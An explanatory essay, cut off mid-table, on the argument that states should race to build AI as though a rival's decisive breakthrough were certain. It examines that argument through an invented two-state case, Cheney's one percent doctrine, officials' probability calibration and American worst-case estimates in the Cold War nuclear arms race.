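# Planning against a rival's unlikely breakthrough, from the Cold War to AI

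## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The decisive-advantage argument holds that a state should invest as if a rival were certain to gain a decisive advantage first, even if the chance is small. A decisive advantage is a lead large and lasting enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. Versions of the argument appear in Cold War arms planning and in US Vice-President Dick Cheney's rule that officials should treat a one per cent chance of some catastrophic threats as a certainty. Proponents of the newest version fear that a rival will be the first to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do.

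In an invented case, Norland and Vesria are rival states of about equal strength. Scientists in both countries learn of a new kind of weapon that, if it worked, would disable an enemy's entire armed forces in an afternoon. They put the chance of its working at perhaps one in a hundred. Norland's finance minister wants to wait for better evidence. The military advisers argue that if the weapon works and Vesria has it first, Norland will never again make its own decisions, and no sum of money compares with that loss. They conclude that Norland must build the weapon, whatever it costs.

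The advisers accept the scientists' estimate. If the minister repeats that the weapon will probably fail, they will agree and still ask for the money. An effective objection therefore has to challenge an assumption they left unstated.

The advisers did not say what the one-in-a-hundred chance refers to. The scientists estimated the chance that the weapon can work at all, which is different from the chance that Vesria builds it before Norland does, or that Vesria then attacks. Vesria might never fund the project, or it might build the weapon and use it only to bargain or keep it in reserve. Each extra step can only lower the chance of the whole sequence. The advisers could fairly reply that a state with a decisive advantage need not attack, because a threat would be enough. But then they fear coercion, and should give the minister an estimate of how likely that is. Vesria could also start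 a war with the forces it already has, even if the weapon fails.

### Five assumptions

Spelled out, the advisers' case needs all of these to be true:

1. The breakthrough is possible.
2. The rival could reach it first.
3. The resulting advantage would be decisive, and it would last.
4. One's own investment would reduce the danger.
5. That investment would not create dangers of similar size.

Advocates seldom set out such premises. Mateusz, who analysed the AI version for the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that people usually debate the conclusion that the United States should race and leave the premises in the background. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct the same version from its proponents' writing and find four assumptions: that the technology is feasible soon, that sole control of it gives a decisive advantage, that a nation's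 security and prosperity depend on who holds that advantage, and that some other state is racing or probably will. Much of their criticism concerns whether racing would make the racer safer, which none of the four assumptions covers.

The assumption that the breakthrough is possible is the easiest to grant, because the argument requires only a weak version of it. Jim Mitre of RAND, an American policy research organisation, told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) that the technology was plausible and its consequences so profound that security officials should plan for it. That reasoning is hard to fault. But as Mateusz points out, a technology can be possible in principle and still be too far off to justify a major investment now. The case made by Norland's advisers depends on the technology being within reach.

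Whether the rival could get there first depends on what it wants as well as what it can do. Karl Mueller, also of RAND, suggests that China's leaders might be content to let American companies do the pioneering, expecting China to put the results to better use (his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). If Vesria is not trying, Norland has less reason to hurry, and hurrying may prompt Vesria to start.

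The advisers also assume that building the weapon makes Norland safer. It might, because Norland could finish first, finish soon enough afterwards to deter Vesria, discover a defence, or learn that the weapon does not work and stop worrying. But if Vesria still finishes first and strikes the same day, Norland's half-finished weapon is useless. And if Vesria's spies steal Norland's results, Norland's work will advance Vesria's programme too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such theft is a current problem for AI because, at the level of security they saw in 2025, companies could not stop a determined state from stealing their models.

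The remaining dangers are those that the investment itself creates. If a one in a hundred chance of catastrophe is enough to justify the programme, the advisers cannot dismiss a one in a hundred chance that the programme leads to catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) identifies three such dangers for AI: the rival may overtake the state that started the race, the race may set off a war, and people may lose control of the systems they build. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race attractive also imply that it is extremely dangerous. Those beliefs are that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. A state that expects to lose everything has a strong reason to take desperate action before the other side finishes.

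The argument assumes that whoever builds the AI will stay in control of it, which is easy to overlook. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, place this assumption at the centre of what they call the dominance doctrine, the view that the first state or company to build sufficiently advanced AI will overpower everyone else. If the builder instead loses control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the system, much the same forecast of very powerful AI becomes a forecast of human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

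The advisers therefore allow for doubt in only one part of their argument. They freely admit that the weapon may be impossible, and let the stakes make up for it. But they admit no doubt about the benefits of their own programme. This matters because spending Norland's money on a remote danger is much easier to justify if the money would almost surely remove the danger than if it would probably leave it untouched.

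Leaders can act on all five assumptions without any of them being true. Mueller argues that stability depends less on how close anyone is to the breakthrough than on what decision-makers believe about it, and Mitre made a similar point to the senators about perceived capabilities. If Vesria's government is convinced that Norland is a year from success, it may act on that belief whatever Norland's actual progress.

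### What counts as decisive

The strongest definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". Bostrom meant enough superiority, technological and otherwise, for whoever holds the lead "to achieve complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adopt this definition, and so does Mateusz.

The EA Forum's topic page *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that world domination may require much more than the power to destroy, because a dominant state might also have to be safe from every present and future attack. The page adds that the requirements depend on the circumstances, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The weapon Norland imagines would let Vesria dominate the world only if Vesria, after disabling Norland's forces, could also govern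 or permanently intimidate Norland and everyone else. The advisers did not address whether Vesria could do this.

Proponents of racing distinguish an ordinary lead from a decisive one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that a lead in hypersonic missiles or stealth is desirable but not strictly necessary, because a country that falls behind in one such technology can compensate with strengths elsewhere. Aschenbrenner puts superintelligence in a different class. Other advocates are less precise. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", which Mateusz treats as equivalent to Bostrom's notion. The two seem different, because a state can be militarily superior for decades without being able to dictate to a well-armed rival.

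Mateusz's own best example makes the same trouble for the equation. The few dozen to few hundred inhabitants of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, live with stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. No gap between modern states comes near that one, and still the stronger side has not imposed its will at a moral cost it would accept. (The stronger side also has almost nothing to gain there, as Mateusz concedes, so the example shows only that power does not turn into control by itself.)

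If the advantage is not decisive, most of the urgency disappears. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the winner of such a race could not dominate the loser, who might eventually catch up. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume as Mueller, expects nuclear deterrence to survive advanced AI and concludes that there is "less reason to take costly or extreme policy measures" out of fear that China will develop it first.

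The AI version of the argument uses two further terms for the breakthrough. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every cognitive field. Rendall and colleagues write that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Definitions of AGI vary in ways that matter to the argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require AGI to equal the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Mueller requires it to be capable of improving itself without human help, which enthusiasts expect to lead to explosive growth and transformed armies. Anyone who grants that AGI is possible under a definition like Mueller's has already granted a good part of the case that it would be decisive, whereas under a plainer definition, whether AGI is possible and whether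 it would be decisive are separate questions.

### Hedge, race or strike

Suppose the minister concedes that Norland must do something. It could do at least three things, and the advisers shift between them in their reasoning.

Norland could make a limited hedge by funding a small research team, watching Vesria's laboratories, and making its own forces harder for this or any other weapon to disable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a broadly similar but larger hedge for the United States. They would make the country's AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. They state explicitly that their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it.

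Or Norland could invest to the maximum, as the advisers asked. In AI this means racing, which is developing the technology mainly to have it before a rival does, and accepting less caution to get there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing creates two priorities: avoiding any rule that might slow the racer's own development, and trying to slow down everyone else's.

Norland could also attack. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and is made when the rival is not about to attack. Mueller's definition covers armed force and related means such as cyberattacks. Possible targets include data centres, power lines and researchers. For example, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote in *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a 2025 essay for *Time*, that the United States might rationally threaten to sabotage China's AI data centres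 if China were about to reach superintelligence first. The side that is ahead might also be tempted to attack. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

These responses require very different assumptions. A hedge requires little more than that the breakthrough is possible and the hedge is inexpensive. Maximal investment requires all five assumptions. A preventive attack doesn't require that Norland's own programme would help, but it does require that the strike would succeed and that any war that followed would be bearable. An adviser who has made a good case for a hedge has therefore not justified maximal investment, though the two cases are easily confused in a budget meeting. Anyone who believes that nothing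 compares with losing should also explain why that belief doesn't justify bombing Vesria's laboratories now.

Even if Norland knew that Vesria would finish the weapon in ten years, the advisers' conclusion, "whatever it costs", would not follow. Norland would still have to choose between a cheap defence, a ruinous programme and an attempt to negotiate. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay replying to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack.

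### Two ways to weigh a small chance

The minister and the advisers are also using different rules for decisions under uncertainty. The minister uses expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines a closely related concept, expected utility, in which utility measures how far one outcome is preferable to the alternatives. Utility need not be money, so the loss of a country's independence can go on the same scale as the cost of a laboratory. The probabilities in that definition are the chances that a particular *act* will lead to each outcome, so Norland would have to compare its prospects if it builds the weapon with its prospects if it does not. The scientists' figure of one in a hundred is not enough on its own to work out either.

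The advisers favour worst-case planning, in which a government sets forces or budgets by the most dangerous thing a rival might be able to do rather than by what it will probably do. This is attractive when nobody knows the odds and an underestimate could be fatal, but it has no obvious stopping point, because an adviser can always imagine a worse weapon. Thinking about the worst case does not commit anyone to a race, however. Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, want Washington to prepare for policy trade-offs and geopolitical shifts that may arrive within the decade and to be ready to change its plans. They want to strengthen American competitiveness, but also want policymakers to weigh competing AI strategies "with humility and caution".

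Critics from decision theory object that how much to invest depends on how likely the breakthrough is and how much the money would reduce the danger, so below some threshold even a dreadful possibility does not justify the expense. Critics from game theory object that Vesria's advisers can reason the same way, and that when each state arms against the other's possible breakthrough, both can end up less safe, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

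## What was the one percent doctrine, and how well can officials judge small chances?

The best-known official statement that a small chance should count as a certainty dates from November 2001, two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had learned that two Pakistanis with nuclear expertise, Mahmood and Majeed, had met al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in Afghanistan that August to discuss building a nuclear device. Both men belonged to an organisation called UTN, and Libya's intelligence chief told the CIA that UTN had also tried to sell Libya a bomb.

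Ron Suskind, an American journalist, described the resulting White House briefing in his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine* and read the key page aloud in a PBS NewsHour interview of the same title. In Suskind's account, Vice-President Dick Cheney said after hearing the briefing that even a one per cent chance of Pakistani scientists helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear bomb had to count "as a certainty, in terms of our response". Cheney added that the matter was about the response, not analysis or the weight of the evidence. Suskind called this the Cheney doctrine and thought it separated analysis from action, which American foreign policy had mostly kept together.

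The one percent doctrine and the decisive-advantage argument treat probability the same way. In both, once the feared outcome is bad enough, its likelihood stops affecting the size of the response. The doctrine only partly fits the argument, though, because al-Qaeda was not a rival state and a single bomb would not have let it impose its will on the United States.

### How good is the quotation?

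Many later writers repeat Cheney's words, generally taking them from Suskind's book. Time, for example, quotes them from the book along with Cheney's phrase for the new kind of threat, a "low-probability, high-impact event". The closest thing to a second witness is George Tenet, then director of the CIA, who gave the briefing and later published a memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007).

In Tenet's version, Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. A CIA analyst replied that it probably did not, but could not assure him of this. Cheney then said that if there was a one per cent chance that it did, "you have to pursue it as if it were true".

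The two versions agree on the month, the subject and the figure, but differ on the threat and the response. In Suskind's version, Cheney is talking about a one per cent chance that scientists are helping al-Qaeda. In Tenet's, it is a one per cent chance that al-Qaeda already has a bomb, which is far more alarming. Tenet's word "pursue" could mean no more than investigate, whereas a government that treats a threat as certain, as in Suskind's version, might go to war over it. Tenet also leaves out the remark about analysis and response, so Suskind is the only source for the most quoted part of the doctrine. Tenet is not a neutral check on Suskind, because his memoir came out a year after Suskind's book and he complains in it that people have misinterpreted the remark.

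According to Tenet, Cheney meant the rule only for weapons of mass destruction (nuclear, biological and chemical) in the hands of terrorists, where "conventional risk assessments no longer applied", and did not mean that officials should ignore contrary evidence. This version is narrower than Suskind's, but still radical. Nobody in either account estimates the chance at one per cent. The figure seems to have been Cheney's way of saying "small, but not zero".

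### The cheap version

The rule first led to action the next day, when Bush sent Tenet to Islamabad to see Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf. Musharraf objected that the Americans were talking about "men hiding in caves". Tenet asked for a tougher investigation of UTN and an inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material. During a polygraph test, Mahmood confirmed the campfire meeting and admitted giving al-Qaeda a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the nuclear material, and bin Laden had asked what would happen if al-Qaeda already had some. Mahmood could not tell whether the question was hypothetical. Tenet concludes that the CIA and its partners had probably disrupted UTN early in its dealings.

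A second scare came in October 2001, when Tenet told Bush that an agent code-named Dragon Fire had reported a small al-Qaeda nuclear bomb in New York City, according to the political scientist Graham Allison in the Carnegie Council's *Nuclear Terrorism* (2004). Officials could not rule it out. Tenet recalls similar rumours from foreign intelligence services and says the Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors to the city, but nobody found a bomb.

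Defenders of the rule have a strong case here, because a flight, some polygraph examiners and a few vans of detectors cost very little compared with the loss of part of a city. They would have been worth the money even if the chance of an attack had been far below one in a hundred. Allison's larger point, that nuclear terrorism is preventable, also supports acting early. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on terrorists seeking such weapons and was at the briefing, had not taken bin Laden's nuclear talk very seriously before news of the campfire meeting, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *One man's quest to keep nukes away from Al Qaeda*.

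Experts disagreed about how real the danger was. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research institute at the US military academy, describes al-Qaeda's weapons research as amateur and puts the budget of its chemical and biological programme at $2,000 to $4,000. The researcher Brynjar Lia said in RFE/RL's *Do we "get" Al-Qaeda and its goals?* that the recipes in jihadist manuals did not work. Mowatt-Larssen answered that agencies which share this view risk a terrible surprise. Bush appointed a commission to examine the intelligence, and the al-Qaeda chapter of its report (the WMD Commission's *Case Study*) found that the agencies had been right that al-Qaeda had little ability to cause mass casualties with such weapons, but had underestimated how far its biological programme had advanced.

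Officials did not need to treat a one per cent chance as a certainty to justify sending a few detectors to Manhattan, because ordinary expected value was enough. If the government had been certain that there was a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, it would have tried to evacuate it. Instead, it sent equipment and did not tell the public. Even in the worst weeks, officials were scaling their response to the odds, which is not what Cheney called for in November.

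### The expensive version

Suskind wrote that the remark would frame the administration's responses for years. That is Suskind's reading, and the main test of it is Iraq.

The administration's National Security Strategy of September 2002 uses some of the same reasoning. It argues that the greater the threat, the greater the risk of inaction, and so the stronger the case for acting first, even without knowing when or where an enemy would strike. The strategy calls this pre-emption, but it also covers preventive attacks on states that were not about to attack anyone. However, it contains no one per cent rule, and it says that the United States would not use force in every such case.

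The following month Bush argued against waiting for complete evidence, because the "smoking gun" might be "a mushroom cloud". In an interview carried by Michigan Public (2007), the interviewer confronted Tenet with that line and with Cheney's statement that Iraq had "reconstituted nuclear weapons". Tenet replied that the CIA had believed Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but had not expected it to have a weapon until some time between 2007 and 2009.

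The administration presented the threat from Iraq as established. If it had applied the one percent doctrine openly, it would have told Americans that Iraq was probably years from a bomb but that even a small risk was intolerable. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) compared the classified intelligence estimate of October 2002 with the public version and found that uncertainties in the first were presented as facts in the second. The public version also left out dissents by the Energy Department, the Air Force and the State Department's intelligence bureau, and described disputed judgments as what "most analysts" believed. The WMD Commission told Bush that his daily briefings before the war had also overstated the case, through "attention-grabbing headlines and repetition of questionable data".

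The claims were wrong. Salon (2007), reviewing Tenet's memoir, wrote that everything the CIA had asserted with "high confidence" about Iraq's dangerous weapons proved false. The American-led Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991, and it found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. According to Liberties' *Iraq After Twenty Years*, more than 200,000 Iraqis died in the war and the violence that followed, and almost nine million, about a third of the pre-war population, fled abroad or lost their homes. About 4,500 American service members also died.

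Historians disagree about why the United States invaded Iraq, and so about whether the doctrine helped cause the war. Joseph Stieb's *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) sorts them into two schools. The security school holds that Bush invaded mainly to protect the country from the combined threat of Iraqi weapons and terrorists, in which case Cheney's rule could have played a large part. The hegemony school holds that he invaded to preserve and extend American dominance, which would make the talk of small chances and mushroom clouds mostly a way to sell the war.

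Melvyn Leffler's *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023) is the leading recent book on the security side of the debate over the Iraq war. A reviewer for the CIA (2023) summarises its explanation as fear, power and hubris. Leffler relied heavily on interviews with the people who planned the war, and Stieb, in *Confronting the Iraq War* (2023), asks how far a historian can trust their accounts. The worry is fair, because policymakers whose war went badly have good reason to remember being frightened. The historians who discussed the book for H-Diplo (2023) admired the research but were not wholly convinced.

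Some of the timing also counts against the doctrine as the main cause of the invasion. Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, was urging action against Iraq within days of the September attacks, two months before the briefing. Tenet wrote of that discussion, "I recall no mention of WMD," according to The New York Review of Books. The Nation's *Tenet's Treachery* reports that he also doubted such weapons were the principal cause of the war. The journalist Robert Draper wrote that there was "no 'process' of any kind" behind the decision, a judgement that Duck of Minerva, an international relations blog, cites with approval. If he is right, there may have been no meeting at which anyone weighed a probability. The doctrine probably made the invasion easier to defend inside the government, but there is little evidence that it decided the matter.

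Cheney was unrepentant in a television interview of September 2006, saying "I think we got it right", Media Matters reports. In the White House (2006) transcript, the interviewer cites a poll in which 54 per cent of Americans believed that involvement in Iraq or Afghanistan was creating more terrorists. Cheney replied, "I can't buy that." The exchange concerns the assumption that did the most damage in Iraq, which was that the response would not create dangers of its own.

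### Putting numbers on words

Cheney's one per cent sounds more exact than the words intelligence agencies normally use to express doubt. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to found American intelligence analysis, spent years trying to make those words more precise. In a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet bloc a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

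Kent's remedy was a fixed scale:

| Term | Chance | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | none |
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |
| Impossible | 0% | none |

The agencies never adopted Kent's scale as a common standard. Kent blamed the "poets", who distrusted numbers and had long quarrelled with the "mathematicians". Cheney's own statements show the problem with vagueness. In May 2002 he called another attack on the United States "almost a certainty" and said it might come tomorrow, next week or next year (reported in Dawn). "Almost a certainty" is about 93 per cent on Kent's scale, but because Cheney gave no deadline, nobody could ever show the forecast to be wrong.

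Even Kent's scale is no help with the one percent doctrine, because it has no term for a one per cent chance. Its lowest term above "impossible" is "almost certainly not", which covers roughly 2 to 12 per cent. An analyst would use that same term for a 2 per cent chance and a 12 per cent chance.

### Testing the officials

Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, has the largest public set of data on whether officials' probabilities deserve trust. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), he surveyed 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four institutions for advanced military education, in Canada, Norway and the United States and at NATO. Nearly three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. They made 63,130 judgements in nineteen sessions between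 2015 and 2023.

Each survey had 30 to 40 statements, and the officials gave the chance that each was true. Most concerned present facts, for instance whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Some were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022. Friedman then checked whether the officials were well calibrated, meaning that the statements they rated at 30 per cent turned out true 30 per cent of the time.

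The officials were overconfident. Statements that they rated at 90 per cent were true 57 per cent of the time, and statements that they rated at 10 per cent were true 32 per cent of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, by answering 0 or 100, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman also scored each official by averaging the squared gap between each answer and the truth, so a lower score is better. Answering "50 per cent" to everything would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of officials scored worse than 0.250. They could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence outweighed the benefit.

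Some officials answered in words, using the vocabulary that the US National Intelligence Council then recommended. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time, and those they called a "remote" chance were true 12 per cent of the time.

Friedman's officials answered quick surveys without the drafting and argument that go into a real estimate, so the results describe intuition. Still, Cheney's remark was also a quick reaction in a meeting. Friedman notes that studies of actual intelligence work are smaller and disagree. David Mandel and Alan Barnes found that 1,514 Canadian intelligence forecasts were *under*confident. Nicholas Miller studied 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, the closest match to Cheney's problem, and found them badly overconfident at first but better in later years. Overconfidence also seems partly correctable. Officials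 who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored better than those who did not, at 0.274 against 0.291.

Although events that officials call remote happen often, Friedman also found a bias that could lead officials to overrate threats. For 280 questions, half the officials saw one version (has Boko Haram killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010?) and half saw the reverse. The two average answers should have added up to 100 per cent, but they added up to 110. People find it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false, and Friedman suggests that this contributes to the inflation of threats. In 2002, for example, American analysts concentrated on whether the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing were for enriching uranium, and gave too little weight to the duller and correct explanation, that they were for conventional rockets.

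The 12 per cent figure should not be applied to terrorist bombs. Many of the survey's statements were true, whereas nearly all the rumours that reach a government about hidden nuclear weapons are false. An official who is too dismissive of statements like the survey's could easily be too credulous about such rumours.

### When the number stops mattering

Even if officials had a reliable figure, they might not use it. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. For some the outcome was losing $20, and they would typically pay $1 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of it and $18 to avoid a 99 per cent chance, roughly in line with the odds. For others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and they would typically pay $7 to avoid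 a 1 per cent chance and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance.

So when the danger was vivid, making it ninety-nine times as likely raised the amount people said they would pay to avoid it by less than half. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency probability neglect. The payments were imaginary and the shock was mild, so the study is weak evidence about how officials decide in cabinet meetings. But a nuclear explosion in New York is far more vivid than a shock, and Cheney's rule would have officials deliberately neglect probability, as these people seem to have done without noticing.

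If "one per cent" is wrong, a government could spend far too much or far too little on a threat. Suppose it has a list of a hundred separate threats, each labelled one per cent likely to be real, and each of which would cost $1 trillion if it were. If the label is right, about one threat on the list is real, and it is worth paying up to $10 billion to remove any one of them completely. If the true chance is 12 per cent, about a dozen are real and the limit rises to $120 billion. If it is one in ten thousand, there is only about a one per cent chance that any threat on the list is real, and the limit falls to $100 million. A government that treated each threat as a certainty would pay up to $1 trillion to remove each one, whatever the true chance.

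Experience corrects such errors slowly. Suppose fifty similar warnings all prove false. If 10 per cent of such warnings were true, a run like that would occur only about once in two hundred tries, so a rate that high looks very unlikely. But the same run would occur about 60 per cent of the time if 1 per cent were true, and nearly always if one in ten thousand were. Fifty false alarms therefore do little to distinguish a 1 per cent threat from one a hundred times less likely. A breakthrough that can happen only once, in weapons or in AI, provides even less evidence.

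A defender of Cheney could argue that if nobody can tell 1 per cent from 12, a rule that gives the same answer for both may be safer. But somebody still has to decide which threats reach the 1 per cent threshold. A chance of one in ten thousand presumably does not call for the full response, or the government would have to act on every rumour. Cheney wanted to take the decision out of the analysts' hands, but his rule would still depend on their ability to tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand.

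## How did worst-case estimates shape the nuclear arms race?

Nobody can now check whether the chance that worried Cheney was one in a hundred. The nuclear arms race offers better evidence, because analysts were forecasting countable things, such as bombers and missile launchers, and the US government has since released many of the secret forecasts. Five episodes, from the first atomic bomb to an intelligence dispute of 1976, show Americans planning against the worst. The people in charge mostly thought the danger was likely in the first three, and argued from a small or unknown chance only in the last two.

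### The German bomb

Allied scientists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. HistoryNet reports that German researchers started on uranium two years before the Americans did, and that after an Allied raid on a Norwegian plant, Germany quickly repaired it to make heavy water, an ingredient for reactors. The historian Vincent Houghton writes that the Americans believed the German project was well ahead of theirs. The United States responded with the Manhattan Project, which spent about $2 billion and produced the first atomic bombs.

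According to the Nuclear Museum, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project would probably fail, and they never turned their research into an industrial programme. The Americans did not know this, so General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a mission code-named Alsos to Europe to find out. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from captured Strasbourg papers that the Germans did not have an atomic bomb and would probably not get one soon. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit, who later called the evidence irrefutable and pointed out that it came eight months before the first American test.

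So the Americans had been racing against nobody for about two years. The original decision was not foolish, given what they knew at the time, but it is troubling that the discovery changed so little. Work on the bomb continued at full speed, and in August 1945 the United States dropped two on Japan, whose own nuclear research had never been the reason for the project.

After overestimating the Germans, American intelligence underestimated the Soviets. Houghton reports a consensus that the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb was 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

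### The hydrogen bomb

That surprise led directly to the next decision, whether to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super". The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, was considering the bomb in the autumn of 1949. The commissioners' memorandum to President Truman, in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, describes a weapon that would obliterate 100 or more square miles.

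The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised against building the hydrogen bomb, even though it gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. All eight members present opposed such an effort, but they split over how absolute the refusal should be. The majority of six thought the United States should never build the bomb, and hoped to set an example by limiting "the totality of war". The minority, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

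The majority accepted that the Soviets might build the Super first but denied that it would be decisive. They argued that American work on the weapon would not deter the Soviets from pursuing their own, and that if the Soviets ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

On 31 January 1950, Truman decided to pursue the hydrogen bomb. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department adviser on atomic policy, Truman asked whether the Russians could build one, and when his advisers said yes, he replied that there was no choice. This was the decisive-advantage argument in a very short form, which went from what the Soviets could do to what the United States must do without stating the steps in between.

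The advisers were right on the question Truman asked. Soviet physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb before he announced his decision. They tested a device that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. American restraint would therefore probably not have prevented the Soviet bomb.

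In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, nevertheless judged the committee's opposition basically correct. His case depends on the claim that if the United States had waited and the Soviets had gone ahead, American atomic bombs, some of them very large, could still have deterred an attack while the United States caught up. By the time he wrote, York knew how both countries' work had progressed, which Truman could not have known. But the argument about the atomic stockpile did not require hindsight, because the committee had made it in 1949.

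Neither side in the debate over fusion bombs understood what the technology would be good for. In *Rivals, but No "Race"* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter recalled that both had pictured enormous bombs of 25 or 40 megatons, useful only for destroying cities. But fusion also made small and medium bombs lighter and cheaper, which made them easier to put on missiles that could survive an attack.

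### Counting bombers and missiles

At the Moscow air show of July 1955, the Soviets flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand six times, according to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a blog on nuclear policy. American analysts extrapolated Soviet production from the display, and the campaign for more American bombers intensified.

A year later the new U-2 spy plane made five flights over the Soviet Union. According to the CIA's *The End of the Bomber Gap*, its photographs disproved the Air Force's claim that the Soviets had almost 100 Bison bombers. But the photographs could show only existing bombers, and the 1957 estimate still forecast 250 to 450 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers for 1959. In 1958 the agencies cut this forecast to between 100 and 150, according to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, a comparison of the two estimates by the president's son and aide.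 By early 1960 they expected 135 heavy bombers that summer.

After the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Americans feared a "missile gap". A rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could carry a warhead to America, and the question was how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviets would build. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* gives the conclusions of the National Intelligence Estimate of February 1960, the joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies. The analysts thought it crucial whether Soviet leaders could gain an advantage in 1961 that "would enable them to impose their will". Bostrom's readers would describe a decisive advantage in almost the same words half a century later.

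US intelligence analysts judged that even with 400 to 500 missiles ready to fire, the Soviet Union would face retaliation from bombers already in the air, protected missile sites, aircraft carriers and submarines. They saw no sign of a crash programme to build that many, and forecast 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He believed that Soviet leaders would not be content with deterrence and were aiming at "decisive military superiority", and he based his forecast of a far larger force in later years on that presumed aim.

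| Forecast by | Made in | For | Soviet ICBMs forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 2 |
| Air Force | late 1957 | 1960 | 500 | 2 |
| Joint estimate | February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25 |
| Air Force | February 1960 | mid-1961 | 185 | 10–25 |
| Joint estimate | February 1960 | mid-1964 | at least 350 | 205–235 |
| Air Force | February 1960 | mid-1964 | 880 | 205–235 |

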